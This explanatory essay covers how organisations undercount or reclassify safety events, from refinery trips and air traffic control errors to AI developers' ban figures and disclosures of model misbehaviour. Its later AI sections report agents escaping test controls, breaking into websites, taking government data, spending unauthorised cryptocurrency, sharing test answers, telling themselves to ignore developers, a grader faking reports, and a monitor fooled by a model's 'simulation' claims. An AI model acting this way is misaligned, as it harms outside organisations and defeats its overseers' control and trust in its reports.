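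Workers may learn to avoid reporting events when a bad figure brings senior managers to their site. The auditors described a risk but gave no number of hidden events. BP's investigators at Texas City found no direct evidence of deliberate underreporting, although they thought the bonus scheme could discourage reports.

The panel tried to estimate underreporting by comparing BP's figures for near misses and major incidents, such as deaths and large releases. From 2000 to 2005, Cherry Point reported about 1,770 near misses for each major incident, compared with 48 at Toledo and 36 at Carson. The panel considered it unlikely that Cherry Point had more than 35 times as many near misses as the other two refineries.

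But that comparison is misleading, because the number of reported near misses differed much less than the ratios did, averaging 295 a year at Cherry Point, 48 at Toledo and 36 at Carson. Cherry Point's ratio was so high mainly because it had only one major incident in six years. A second would have halved the ratio without any change in reporting. One explanation for the remaining six- to eightfold difference in reported near misses is that some employees at Toledo felt discouraged from reporting, as a 2002 assessment there found.

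*High-potential incidents* are events that would probably have become major incidents if they had turned out worse. One would expect them to outnumber major incidents, but Texas City recorded only five in six years, along with 14 major incidents. From 2000 to 2002, Whiting recorded ten major incidents and no high-potential ones. However, four of the five refineries recorded no high-potential incidents before 2003. They may have hardly used the category until then, in which case the zeros are weak evidence of whether individual workers were willing to report.

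### Research beyond BP

*Near Miss Reporting Behavior and the Safety Climate* (2011), a study at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, supports the idea that managers' attitudes affect reporting. It used scenarios to study employees at three American chemical plants. Employees who thought their managers and supervisors were more committed to safety were also more willing to report near misses. The study's summary gives no figures for the size of this difference. Answers to scenarios also show what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do at the end of a long shift.

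Van der Schaaf and Kanse, in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, ask whether reporting schemes capture a representative sample of events. They describe a near miss as a situation that could have become an accident without a timely and effective recovery. Such recoveries may be hard for any scheme to capture, because an operator who has brought the pressure down and restarted the unit may see the event as a success with nothing left to report.

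Less research has examined why companies fail to report events to regulators. Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, calls this literature "remarkably limited". The paper is a case study of one French chemical plant that failed to report, and focuses mainly on the plant managers' motives. It can show how that failure came about, but because it covers only one plant, it can't show how common such failures are.

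### A valve that a manager tried to hide

Prosecutors proved concealment at Tonawanda Coke, a plant in New York State that made coke from coal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company released coke oven gas containing benzene through a relief valve it had not reported to the authorities. The Associated Press (2014) reported that between 2005 and 2009 the valve regularly opened when pressure in the gas line exceeded the valve's setting.

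Before an EPA inspection in April 2009, a manager told another employee to conceal that the valve released gas during normal operations. The U.S. Department of Justice says the manager was convicted of obstruction of justice and 14 environmental offences, sentenced to 12 months in prison, and fined $20,000.

This goes further than the evidence from Benicia or BP, because the manager knew about the valve, knew that an inspector was coming and gave an instruction to hide what the valve did. An honest count of the lifts would also have made it obvious that the valve was doing the pressure control system's job, since it opened regularly in normal operation.

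In both this case and the one at Benicia, gas escaped into the air, which gave regulators a reason to investigate and something to look for. A trip that works may release nothing, in which case the Bay Area rule would not require the plant to report it, and an inspector who measures emissions would have no reason to suspect it had happened. The plant's control system may still have a record of the trip, but an outsider would need to know that the record exists and have the right to see it.

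## Trips and releases reclassified so that they do not count

A plant's staff can log every trip and still report none of them if they decide that each one falls outside the indicator's definition. They may sincerely believe that their classifications are right.

### A refinery with no near misses

H2Tools, a website on hydrogen safety, reproduces a case from a 2018 CCPS book on safety culture. The case does not name the refinery or give any figures. A new manager found that the monthly count of process safety incidents and near misses had been very low for several years and was zero in the manager's first year. The manager's previous refinery had good figures too, but not that good, so the manager asked how staff arrived at the number.

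The explanation went back five years, to when the refinery was for sale. Several potential buyers had used its high rate of near misses as a reason to offer less, although the near misses were not serious and there had been no incidents. After the sale, the refinery handled near misses less formally. When it later introduced the monthly indicator, the results looked very good.

A further review found that safety instrumented systems had tripped several times in the previous two years. Staff had not counted these trips because, according to an email, "the safeguards had worked as designed". The refinery then aligned its definition with the standards of API and the international oil and gas producers' association (now IOGP). The monthly figures returned to values more typical of a large refinery.

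IOGP first published its standard in 2011, according to its *Enhancing Process Safety in Upstream Operations*, so the uncounted trips probably happened in 2009 or later. Better advice had been available for years by then. *Catching Near Hits* (Wallace, 2000) listed safe emergency shutdowns and relief valve activations among the events to treat as near misses.

Although staff may have learned from the bidding that near misses cost money, the refinery became less formal about them only after the sale, and the account includes no claim that anyone meant to lower the number. The new owner may just have taken less interest in events that did no harm. The bidders may also have misread the original count, since a high rate of near misses with no incidents can be a sign of careful reporting.

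### The case for leaving out successful trips

The argument in the email is stronger than it may seem. *Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS* (Goteti, 2017) works through the design of a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar, with a trip at 3.75 bar, a relief valve that opens at 4 bar and a maximum pressure of 5 bar. The design assumes that the pressure control will fail once in ten years. The trip is then expected to fail on about one demand in 23, and the relief valve on one in 100.

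If these failures are independent, both devices fail on about one demand in 2,300. A failure of the pressure control should therefore lead to a serious injury about once in 23,000 years, which is better than the target of once in 10,000 years.

On these figures, one trip every ten years is expected. Harm would have required two separate devices to fail, which is more than the *slightly* different circumstances in the definition of a near miss. If staff count every successful trip as a near miss, managers may overlook the rare case in which the trip jammed and only the relief valve protected the vessel.

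### Why a successful trip still belongs in the count

The argument depends on the control failing only once in ten years, and a plant can check this only by counting demands. If the control failed once a year, serious injuries would be more than four times as frequent as the target allows, and a plant that ignored successful trips could miss the increase in failures.

The argument also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. AIChE's *Reporting and Investigating Near Misses* (2018) illustrates the danger with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986. The joints in its booster rockets had a primary and a secondary seal. On several earlier launches the primary seal had failed and the secondary had held, and according to AIChE these failures did not seem serious enough to investigate. On the day of the accident, low temperatures caused both seals to fail,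 so multiplying their separate failure rates would have greatly understated the risk.

AIChE also describes a chemical reactor in New Jersey. In six earlier batches, operators could not keep the temperature below its specified maximum, but it did not rise far enough to start a runaway reaction, and nobody investigated. In April 1998 a runaway reaction caused an explosion and fire that injured nine workers. Both examples rely on hindsight, since investigators look for warnings after an accident and seldom study plants where similar warnings were not followed by one. But they show that a safeguard's past successes are weak evidence that it will work next time.

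The email also considers only the trip, not the pressure control, which had already failed, as the filling system had in the storage tank that Travers describes.

The definition the refinery adopted is based on a similar point, that a trip usually means the process came close to the limit of what the equipment could contain. In Goteti's example, the trip acts at 75% of the vessel's maximum pressure. This counts as close because, if the trip had failed, only the relief valve would have been left to stop the pressure from rising further.

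The objection about "slightly different circumstances" depends on the wording of the definition. AIChE's *Near-misses predict future incidents* (2026) quotes a definition covering events that could have caused harm if conditions were different "or were allowed to progress". A trip easily fits this definition, because without it the pressure would have kept rising.

The email's argument justifies investigating a routine trip less thoroughly than one where something jammed, but not leaving it out of the count. CCPS separates demands that the safety system met from demands on which some part of it failed, and treats both as near misses. A plant can report the two groups separately so that routine trips don't obscure the serious ones.

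### Decisions that can remove an event

Even a plant that counts successful trips has to decide which events qualify. Hopkins warns that people may play "clever classification games" to keep the figures low. CCPS guidance shows where such games would be possible, although many of these decisions are difficult even for someone with no stake in the result.

A faulty sensor can trip a unit when nothing is wrong with the process. CCPS therefore counts demands on mechanical shutdown systems only when the signal was valid. An engineer might check the signal by comparing the trip's sensor with the control loop's. But if the control loop failed because its own sensor was reading too low, the trip's correct reading would look like the error, and the engineer could dismiss a genuine demand as a false alarm.

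It can also be hard to tell whether a trip protects people or only equipment. CCPS's list of near misses includes a compressor shutdown triggered by a high liquid level in the drum that feeds it. An engineer could classify this as equipment protection, because liquid can wreck a compressor. But a wrecked compressor can release gas, so the classification depends on how far the engineer follows the consequences.

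Specialists disagree on how to classify gas that passes through a relief valve and burns in a flare. Hopkins reports that some commentators do not consider it a loss of containment. CCPS counts it as one, but puts it in Tier 1 or 2 only if the release is large enough and has one of the listed consequences. Goteti would assign it to Tier 1 or 2 based on the amount of gas sent to the flare. The same large but harmless discharge could therefore be a Tier 1 event at one site and an optional Tier 3 entry at another.

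One of the listed consequences is a discharge to a potentially unsafe location. In an example from CCPS, a relief valve releases more than the Tier 1 quantity, and the wind carries the material towards a raised work platform. This is a Tier 1 event, even if nobody is on the platform, unless the company controls access to it. Controlling access makes workers safer, but the vessel was over-pressured in either case.

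Staff must also decide where one event ends and another begins. CCPS describes a leaking flange that a plant sealed temporarily instead of shutting down. When the sealant failed a few days later, the second leak counted as a new event, though a manager might have preferred to call it a continuation of the first. Releases from several relief valves designed to open in stages as one system count as one event, but releases from separate valves on separate vessels count separately. These rules apply to releases, but each company makes its own for trips, so a power cut that trips six units could count as one event or six.

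A company can sometimes choose between two sources of data when it classifies a release. CCPS gives the example of a spill of 20 barrels of bleach. The product's safety data sheet gives a pH of 13 to 14, which would make the spill a Tier 2 event. A test on the day found a pH of 11.2, for which there is no reporting threshold. The company may use either source but should be consistent. If it picked the more favourable source each time, someone who saw only the yearly total could not tell.

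### A release close to the limit

Classifying losses of containment is less objective than the standard's limits in kilograms may suggest. Hopkins points out that nobody weighs the gas. Engineers calculate its weight from the pressure, the duration and the size of the hole, and have to estimate all three. For flammable gas released outdoors within an hour, Hopkins cites limits of 50 kg for Tier 2 and 500 kg for Tier 1.

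Suppose that natural gas, treated as pure methane at 15°C, leaks from a pipe through a small round hole. If the pressure is constant and well above atmospheric, the standard formula for gas flow gives approximately:

**mass in kg = 0.0069 × pressure in bar × (diameter in mm)² × duration in minutes**

The pressure is absolute, meaning that it includes atmospheric pressure. The factor 0.0069 assumes that the hole lets through 85% of the flow that an ideal opening would. The following estimates, with invented inputs, could all describe the same leak:

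| Estimate | Pressure | Diameter | Duration | Mass | Tier 2 event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 10 bar | 5.0 mm | 30 min | 52 kg | Yes |
| Lower pressure | 9.5 bar | 5.0 mm | 30 min | 49 kg | No |
| Smaller hole | 10 bar | 4.8 mm | 30 min | 48 kg | No |
| Shorter leak | 10 bar | 5.0 mm | 28 min | 48 kg | No |
| All three lower | 9.5 bar | 4.8 mm | 28 min | 42 kg | No |
| All three higher | 10.5 bar | 5.2 mm | 32 min | 63 kg | Yes |

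Changing any one input by 4% to 7% is enough to bring the estimated release below the limit. Such a change is easy to justify when a corroded hole has an irregular edge and nobody saw the leak begin. The 85% is also an assumption, and at 80% the initial estimate falls to 49 kg. The same problem arises at the higher limit, where reducing the hole size from 16 mm to 15 mm, with the initial pressure and duration unchanged, lowers the estimate from about 530 kg to about 466 kg.

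An engineer who recalculated a release until the result fell below the 50 kg limit, and then stopped, could defend every input. The results would still be biased, because the engineer would never recalculate a release that was already below the limit. A single result of 49 kg would not prove this bias, although many such results might look suspicious.

In a worked example from CCPS, propylene leaks from a pipe at 250 pounds an hour for 20 minutes, until operators partly isolate the pipe and reduce the leak to 50 pounds an hour. CCPS calculates that 116 pounds escape in the first hour, just over the Tier 2 limit of 110 pounds (50 kg). If the partial isolation were logged at 17 minutes instead of 20, the calculated total would be about 107 pounds and the leak would no longer count as a Tier 2 event.

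When nobody knows how long a release lasted, the company's assumption can decide the tier. In another CCPS example, an operator finds a 10-barrel solvent spill that was not there at the last inspection, two hours earlier. If the company assumes it all escaped within one hour, the spill exceeds the Tier 1 limit of 7 barrels. Assuming a steady leak over the two hours gives a rate of 5 barrels an hour, which puts the spill in Tier 2. CCPS accepts either assumption, as long as the company uses the same one in every such case.

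The limits also depend on whether the release is indoors. The indoor Tier 1 limit for flammable gas is 50 kg, so the 52 kg leak would move up to Tier 1 if it happened indoors. CCPS defines indoors as a structure with four walls, a floor and a roof, so a shelter with one open side counts as outdoors. If the gas ignites, the tier depends on the cost of the damage instead of the mass released. In a CCPS example, an 800 kg release that would have been in Tier 1 caught fire, did $3,500 of damage and was classed as Tier 2.

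A company may still list a release below the Tier 2 limit in its own Tier 3 records, so the plant may learn from it. But the release does not appear in the figures companies use to compare themselves with one another.

### Controller errors at Dallas/Fort Worth

Hopkins describes how people could manipulate release estimates but gives no example of a company that did. Investigators have documented deliberate reclassification in air traffic control, where they could use recordings to review each decision.

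Controllers at the radar facility for Dallas/Fort Worth airport usually had to keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If a controller let the distance fall below 90% of the minimum, managers were supposed to record an operational error. They could instead blame the pilot alone, or call the case a "non-event" if they found the aircraft had stayed far enough apart.

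*Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) reports on the second investigation of the facility by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The first, in 2005, had found that managers routinely failed to investigate suspected errors. Managers then began to investigate them, but between November 2005 and July 2007 they misclassified 62 events: 52 operational errors and 10 cases in which an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination. Fifteen of the 52 errors were in the two most serious categories.

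Managers often had a choice of measurements, as engineers do when they estimate a leak. Readings from the facility's three radar sensors could differ by up to 300 feet for the same event. Managers often chose a sensor that showed enough separation, even when the one the controller had been using showed too little.

From March to July 2007, the Dallas/Fort Worth facility blamed pilots for 32 losses of separation, but investigators found that eight of these (25%) were controller errors. At similar facilities elsewhere, 14 of the 533 losses blamed on pilots (about 3%) were controller errors. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the Dallas/Fort Worth managers had misclassified the errors intentionally, partly because the errors were obvious and the managers were experienced. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction for events that were controller errors.

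The investigators could not establish a specific motive. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The investigators found no evidence that performance pay had contributed. Reducing operational errors was only one of 30 national targets that affected pay raises, and one facility among more than 125 could hardly influence the result. The facility won an award in 2007 that was based partly on its number of errors, but the investigators did not present this as the motive.

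In April 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, removed the facility's manager and assistant manager, according to AIN's *FAA plans changes for error reporting* (2008). The agency also said it would speed up the introduction there of software that automatically detects losses of separation.

A follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), looked for the same practice at other facilities. Among 372 events that those facilities had blamed on pilots or had not counted as errors, it found only three that they should have reported as operational errors or minor losses of separation. Those facilities worked under the same national targets, so the targets alone cannot explain what the managers at Dallas/Fort Worth did.

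## Why AI developers advertise some safeguard counts and not others

Safety counts at a refinery or a radar facility record the organisation's own failures, but the largest counts that AI developers publish record what their users did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Developers also have to decide whether to publish cases in which their own models misbehaved. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had published 19 by mid-October 2026. Each additional case looks like a fault in the developer's own product, whereas banning more accounts can make the developer look vigilant.

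### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. It continues a series that began with figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and then covered both halves of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
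| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic counts banned accounts rather than banned people. One person can open several accounts, and someone who keeps coming back after a ban adds to the total with each new ban. Anthropic does not give its total number of accounts, so readers cannot work out what share it banned.

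A ban also does not have to involve dangerous use. Anthropic's stated grounds include breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so the total could include someone who used Claude from a country where the company does not offer it. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason.

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have had more users, more misuse, better detection or stricter enforcement, or a few groups may have opened accounts in bulk. The stated grounds for bans were equally broad in both periods, so a change in wording doesn't explain the rise. The published figures don't show which of the other explanations is right.

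The appeal results are the closest available measure of the error rate. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. The total number of mistakes among the 11.4 million bans depends on how many unappealed bans were wrong. Assuming Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, it made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of all bans, if every unappealed ban was deserved. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million.

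The true figure is probably between the two. People who feel wronged have more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand automated accounts, but some of these people will have given up or moved to another company's model.

### What a large total can prove

The total is good evidence that Anthropic looks for violations and acts on some of them. It is much weaker evidence that Claude is hard to misuse, as a comparison with invented figures shows:

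| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that break the rules | 1 million | 10 million |
| Accounts banned | 900,000 | 3 million |
| Share banned | 90% | 30% |
| Rule-breaking accounts left open | 100,000 | 7 million |

Developer B can advertise more than three times as many bans as Developer A, although it leaves 70 times as many rule-breaking accounts open. Suppose Developer B then introduced better sign-up checks that kept out nine million of the ten million rule-breaking accounts. If it still banned 30% of the rest, the total it could advertise would fall to only 300,000, even though its product would be safer.

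The choice of unit can make a total even larger. Blocked cyberattacks are an extreme case, because an attacker can use a program to test every port (a numbered point where a computer accepts connections) on a network. Each address has 65,536 ports, so scanning a small network of 256 addresses takes about 16.8 million connection attempts. A company whose firewall refuses them all could report either 16.8 million blocked attacks or one. Both figures would be true, but a reader who took the larger one to mean 16.8 million separate attackers would be badly misled.

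There is still a good case for publishing ban totals. Because Anthropic publishes its figures in the same form every six months, anyone can see that bans rose eightfold and that appeals succeeded more often, and can ask why. A developer that published nothing would avoid that question. The figures would be more useful if Anthropic also published the number of active accounts and the reasons for the bans, which it presumably has.

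Developers have less freedom to choose a flattering unit when the law requires a report. For example, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies figures that the company had to enter in templates set by EU rules. The figures cover content moderation, enforcement and complaints for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act.

OpenAI's main publication on misuse, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), relies on case studies, including one of a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. This case also shows a weakness in ban totals, because an operator who loses an account with one developer may continue with another, and both developers may count the same operator. But case studies cover only the misuse a developer has found, so they don't show how much it misses.

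### When a small number is the better advertisement

Customers may worry more about a safeguard that gets in their way than about one that stops too little. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that are meant to hinder its use in developing competing models. These safeguards make the model less effective without notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

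The same estimate could have been stated as a large total. If Anthropic handled a hypothetical billion requests a day, 0.03% would be 300,000 a day, or about 110 million a year. A company that wanted to show how hard it worked to stop rivals might have preferred the total. Anthropic gave the percentage because it was reassuring paying customers that the safeguards would probably not affect them.

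OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* similarly warns software developers who build on its models that a flag "does not establish that the user violated a policy". The monitoring can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems. The number of flags would therefore be even weaker evidence about misuse than the number of bans.

Critics can also use a large total against the company that published it. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to their accounts, cites Anthropic's 1.45 million bans from late 2025 to show the scale of the problem, and highlights that only 3.3% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic could cite the same percentage as a sign that its bans are accurate, while the campaign suspects that appeals do not get a real review. Almost any percentage would fit both views, because Anthropic decides the appeals against its own bans.

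### When the developer's own model misbehaves

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out a task by itself, for example by searching websites and running programs. Researchers call it *misalignment* when an agent ignores its instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The developer chose the training, the task and the test environment, so it is responsible for most of what goes wrong, just as a refinery's operator is responsible for most of what causes a relief valve to open.

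In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their controls and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this as a security incident, but it did not disclose an earlier episode in which its agents had exchanged answers to their test questions on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. The agents first posted on May 24. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on June 21, and the posts stopped the next day.

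The researchers published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be covered in research publications, but had handled the Hugging Face break-in under its security incident procedures. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. The article adds that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki episode fitted neither category cleanly.

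Calling the episode research had the same practical effect as classifying a trip as equipment protection, because it took the event out of the category that OpenAI normally disclosed. The explanation may still have been sincere. OpenAI had already described similar behaviour by its coding agents in research publications, and when it began doing so, its agents had rarely affected outsiders.

On September 16, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing such cases. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI is to publish the case within six business days if it needs no further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor one. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. This delay is understandable, since publishing a security flaw before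 its owner has fixed it could help attackers, but it means outsiders wait longest for the cases that matter most to them.

OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by October 16. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and took 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model had questioned whether it had permission and decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

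The total of 19 cases is hard to compare with other counts because it depends on how events are grouped. One case covers uploads to public websites in both October 2025 and January 2026, and another covers 27 summaries in which a model had inserted instructions to itself, including directions to ignore messages from developers. The total also doesn't include the number of runs the models completed without misbehaving.

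Some of the cases also give reason to doubt the detection that the count depends on. Another AI model graded the agent that took the hospital data and did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. Unlike a refinery sensor, which may fail or drift but does not invent reports, an automated grader in a case from October 6 tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

### How long it took to tell the people affected

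A developer told two government bodies, one in Australia and one in Philadelphia, that its model had misused their websites, and both complained about the delay. Their cases make it possible to distinguish how long the developer took to find the misuse from how long it then took to report it.

| | Medicare data portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia police tip form (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | June 19 | July 18 |
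| Developer had found it | By August 12 | Late September |
| Developer told the agency | September 10 | October 7 |
| Time from event to notice | 83 days | 81 days |

The Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information.

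OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by August 12. It first emailed the agency 29 days later, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email after almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach. That is correct counting from June 19, but OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those 83 days. A wish to avoid blame could explain the last 29 days, as could the work of checking what the agent had done, and the released documents do not show the reason. The earlier delay suggests weak monitoring, although a company that would rather not find such events also has less reason to pay for good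 monitoring.

Anthropic told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model sent Philadelphia police a form saying that it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic found the event.

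The police had the tip in their records all along. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police found it only after Anthropic told them to look. Similarly, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department did not process any of them.

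Regulators at Benicia could detect the escaping gas, but an outsider who saw a false tip among other spam, or 20 unusable visa applications among many others, would have almost no reason to suspect an AI developer. These events would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not disclosed them. That makes its disclosure more creditable, and it also makes it harder to guess how many similar events have occurred at other developers.

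### Why the companies published anyway

OpenAI's stated reason is that others can learn from its experience. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common standard for disclosure and that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, hoping to inform shared standards and regulations. That may well be true, but OpenAI promised its framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode. The exposure probably made OpenAI act sooner, and its managers may have realized that silence was riskier than they had thought.

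A developer also cannot keep an event quiet once it has told the organisation affected. The Medicare portal had a flaw that its owner needed to repair, so OpenAI had a practical and moral reason to report it. After that, the Australian government could announce the breach at any time, though the released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce it first.

Competition may also have encouraged disclosure. Anthropic reported its first three break-ins on July 30, soon after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated the two companies' disclosures as parts of one problem. A developer that admits a failure just after a rival does attracts less blame than one that goes first. Customers and officials may also start to ask why the remaining developers have reported nothing.

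The US government also applied pressure, but its strongest demand came after Anthropic had reported the visa applications. On October 9 the White House's AI task force said that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delay. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not say in its statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

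Measuring reporting delay from the date of an event could discourage a developer from reporting one it discovers six months later. Like a refinery manager who inherits hidden relief-valve lifts, the developer can expect criticism however quickly it reports. Measuring delay from the date of discovery would reduce this problem, but it would also reward developers for looking less carefully for events.

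### Who caused the demand, and whether anything stopped it

These cases suggest a rough rule. A demand that an outsider causes tends to bring the developer credit, and one that its own model causes tends to bring blame. It also matters whether a safeguard worked:

| Cause of the demand | A safeguard stopped it | Nothing stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Credit for the developer | Blame, shared with the outsider |
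| Developer's own model | Some credit, but a sign of a fault | Blame for the developer |

A blocked request is a success for the safeguard, but a banned account may be both a success and a failure, because the user may have obtained forbidden help before the ban. Developers usually present bans as successes, and the number of banned accounts does not show how many bans came too late.

Most of the published misbehaviour belongs at the bottom right. Chen attributed OpenAI's cases partly to a lack of security controls that could catch them, and the models in Anthropic's break-ins ran without the cyber safeguards that its released products have. These events therefore resemble releases in Tiers 1 and 2 more than trips in Tier 3. The closest equivalent of a trip would be a monitor stopping a developer's own agent before it did harm. A count of these stops could give earlier warning than a list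 of break-ins, but a developer would have the same reasons as a refinery to want the count low.

Such a count would also depend on how easily the monitored agent can influence the monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its models' break-ins, one that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The monitor classed the model's actions as causing no real harm because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in the same tests.

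Misbehaviour can also advertise a model's abilities. In 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that took an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to post a result on a public website. The same model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI kept the report off its official social media account because it worried people would see the report as self-promotional hype. Mowshowitz found the worry plausible, and praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and reporting the problem candidly.

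If that account is right, OpenAI saw that a failure could work as an advertisement and chose to publicise it less. This is a limited exception to the rule about blame, because a model that escapes to post a record-breaking result may impress investors and engineers, but a false murder tip is unlikely to impress anyone.

### Evidence that a figure was distorted

A reason to inflate a total is not evidence that anyone did. Anthropic's ban figures include some that a company interested only in impressive totals would have left out. Bans fell by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the company published the lower number in the same format. It also published figures showing that the share of successful appeals had tripled, which critics could use against it. Omitting the number of accounts may still be self-serving, but it doesn't make the totals false.

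Anthropic has explained that its first count of break-ins was too low because its search missed some transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) in which Claude had internet access. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which Anthropic reported in July. In August, staff came across the missed transcripts while preparing material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

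The same search can produce a rate that sounds negligible or one roughly 90 times higher, depending on what is counted. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and passed on only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Many of the rest probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The four incidents also comprise seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four of them. Seven runs in 9.2 million transcripts is about one in 1.3 million.

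The false tip and the visa applications came to light after that search, but they don't contradict its result because Anthropic considers them less severe than the break-ins. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the company grouped the later events into four categories of behaviour and did not name the organisations, at the request of some of those affected. Readers therefore cannot get a total by combining the two reports.

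Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that it believed its targets were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. The first explanation reflected better on Anthropic's product, but the company attributes it to haste and published the less favorable one itself.

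The wiki episode is the strongest evidence that a developer withheld an event it knew about. But OpenAI had not yet published a count that left the episode out, and nobody has produced an instruction to hide it. The equivalent of the Dallas/Fort Worth recordings for OpenAI's 19 cases would be a list of everything employees flagged, including cases that reviewers decided not to publish.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR this kind of access to its break-ins. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it by agreement.

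## Over-reporting where missing a case is punished

An organisation can inflate a count, even with no wish to impress anyone, if it expects punishment for each case it fails to report and none for reporting a harmless one. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem with an economic model of how banks decide which customers to report for money laundering.

### Why a bank reports more as fines rise

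Since 1996, American banks have had to file a *suspicious activity report* on any transaction they consider suspicious, such as a series of cash deposits just under the $10,000 threshold for a separate, automatic report. Regulators left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn exactly what to avoid.

Banks can pay heavily for missing cases. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file reports, and Riggs Bank paid $25 million. But a bank pays no fine for reporting an honest customer. One mistaken report was about Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader.

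In the model, a bank can pay to check a transaction. The check gives a high or a low signal, which is right more often than not but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report is too short to convey everything the bank knows, so the authority learns that the bank was suspicious but not how suspicious. If the authority later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank.

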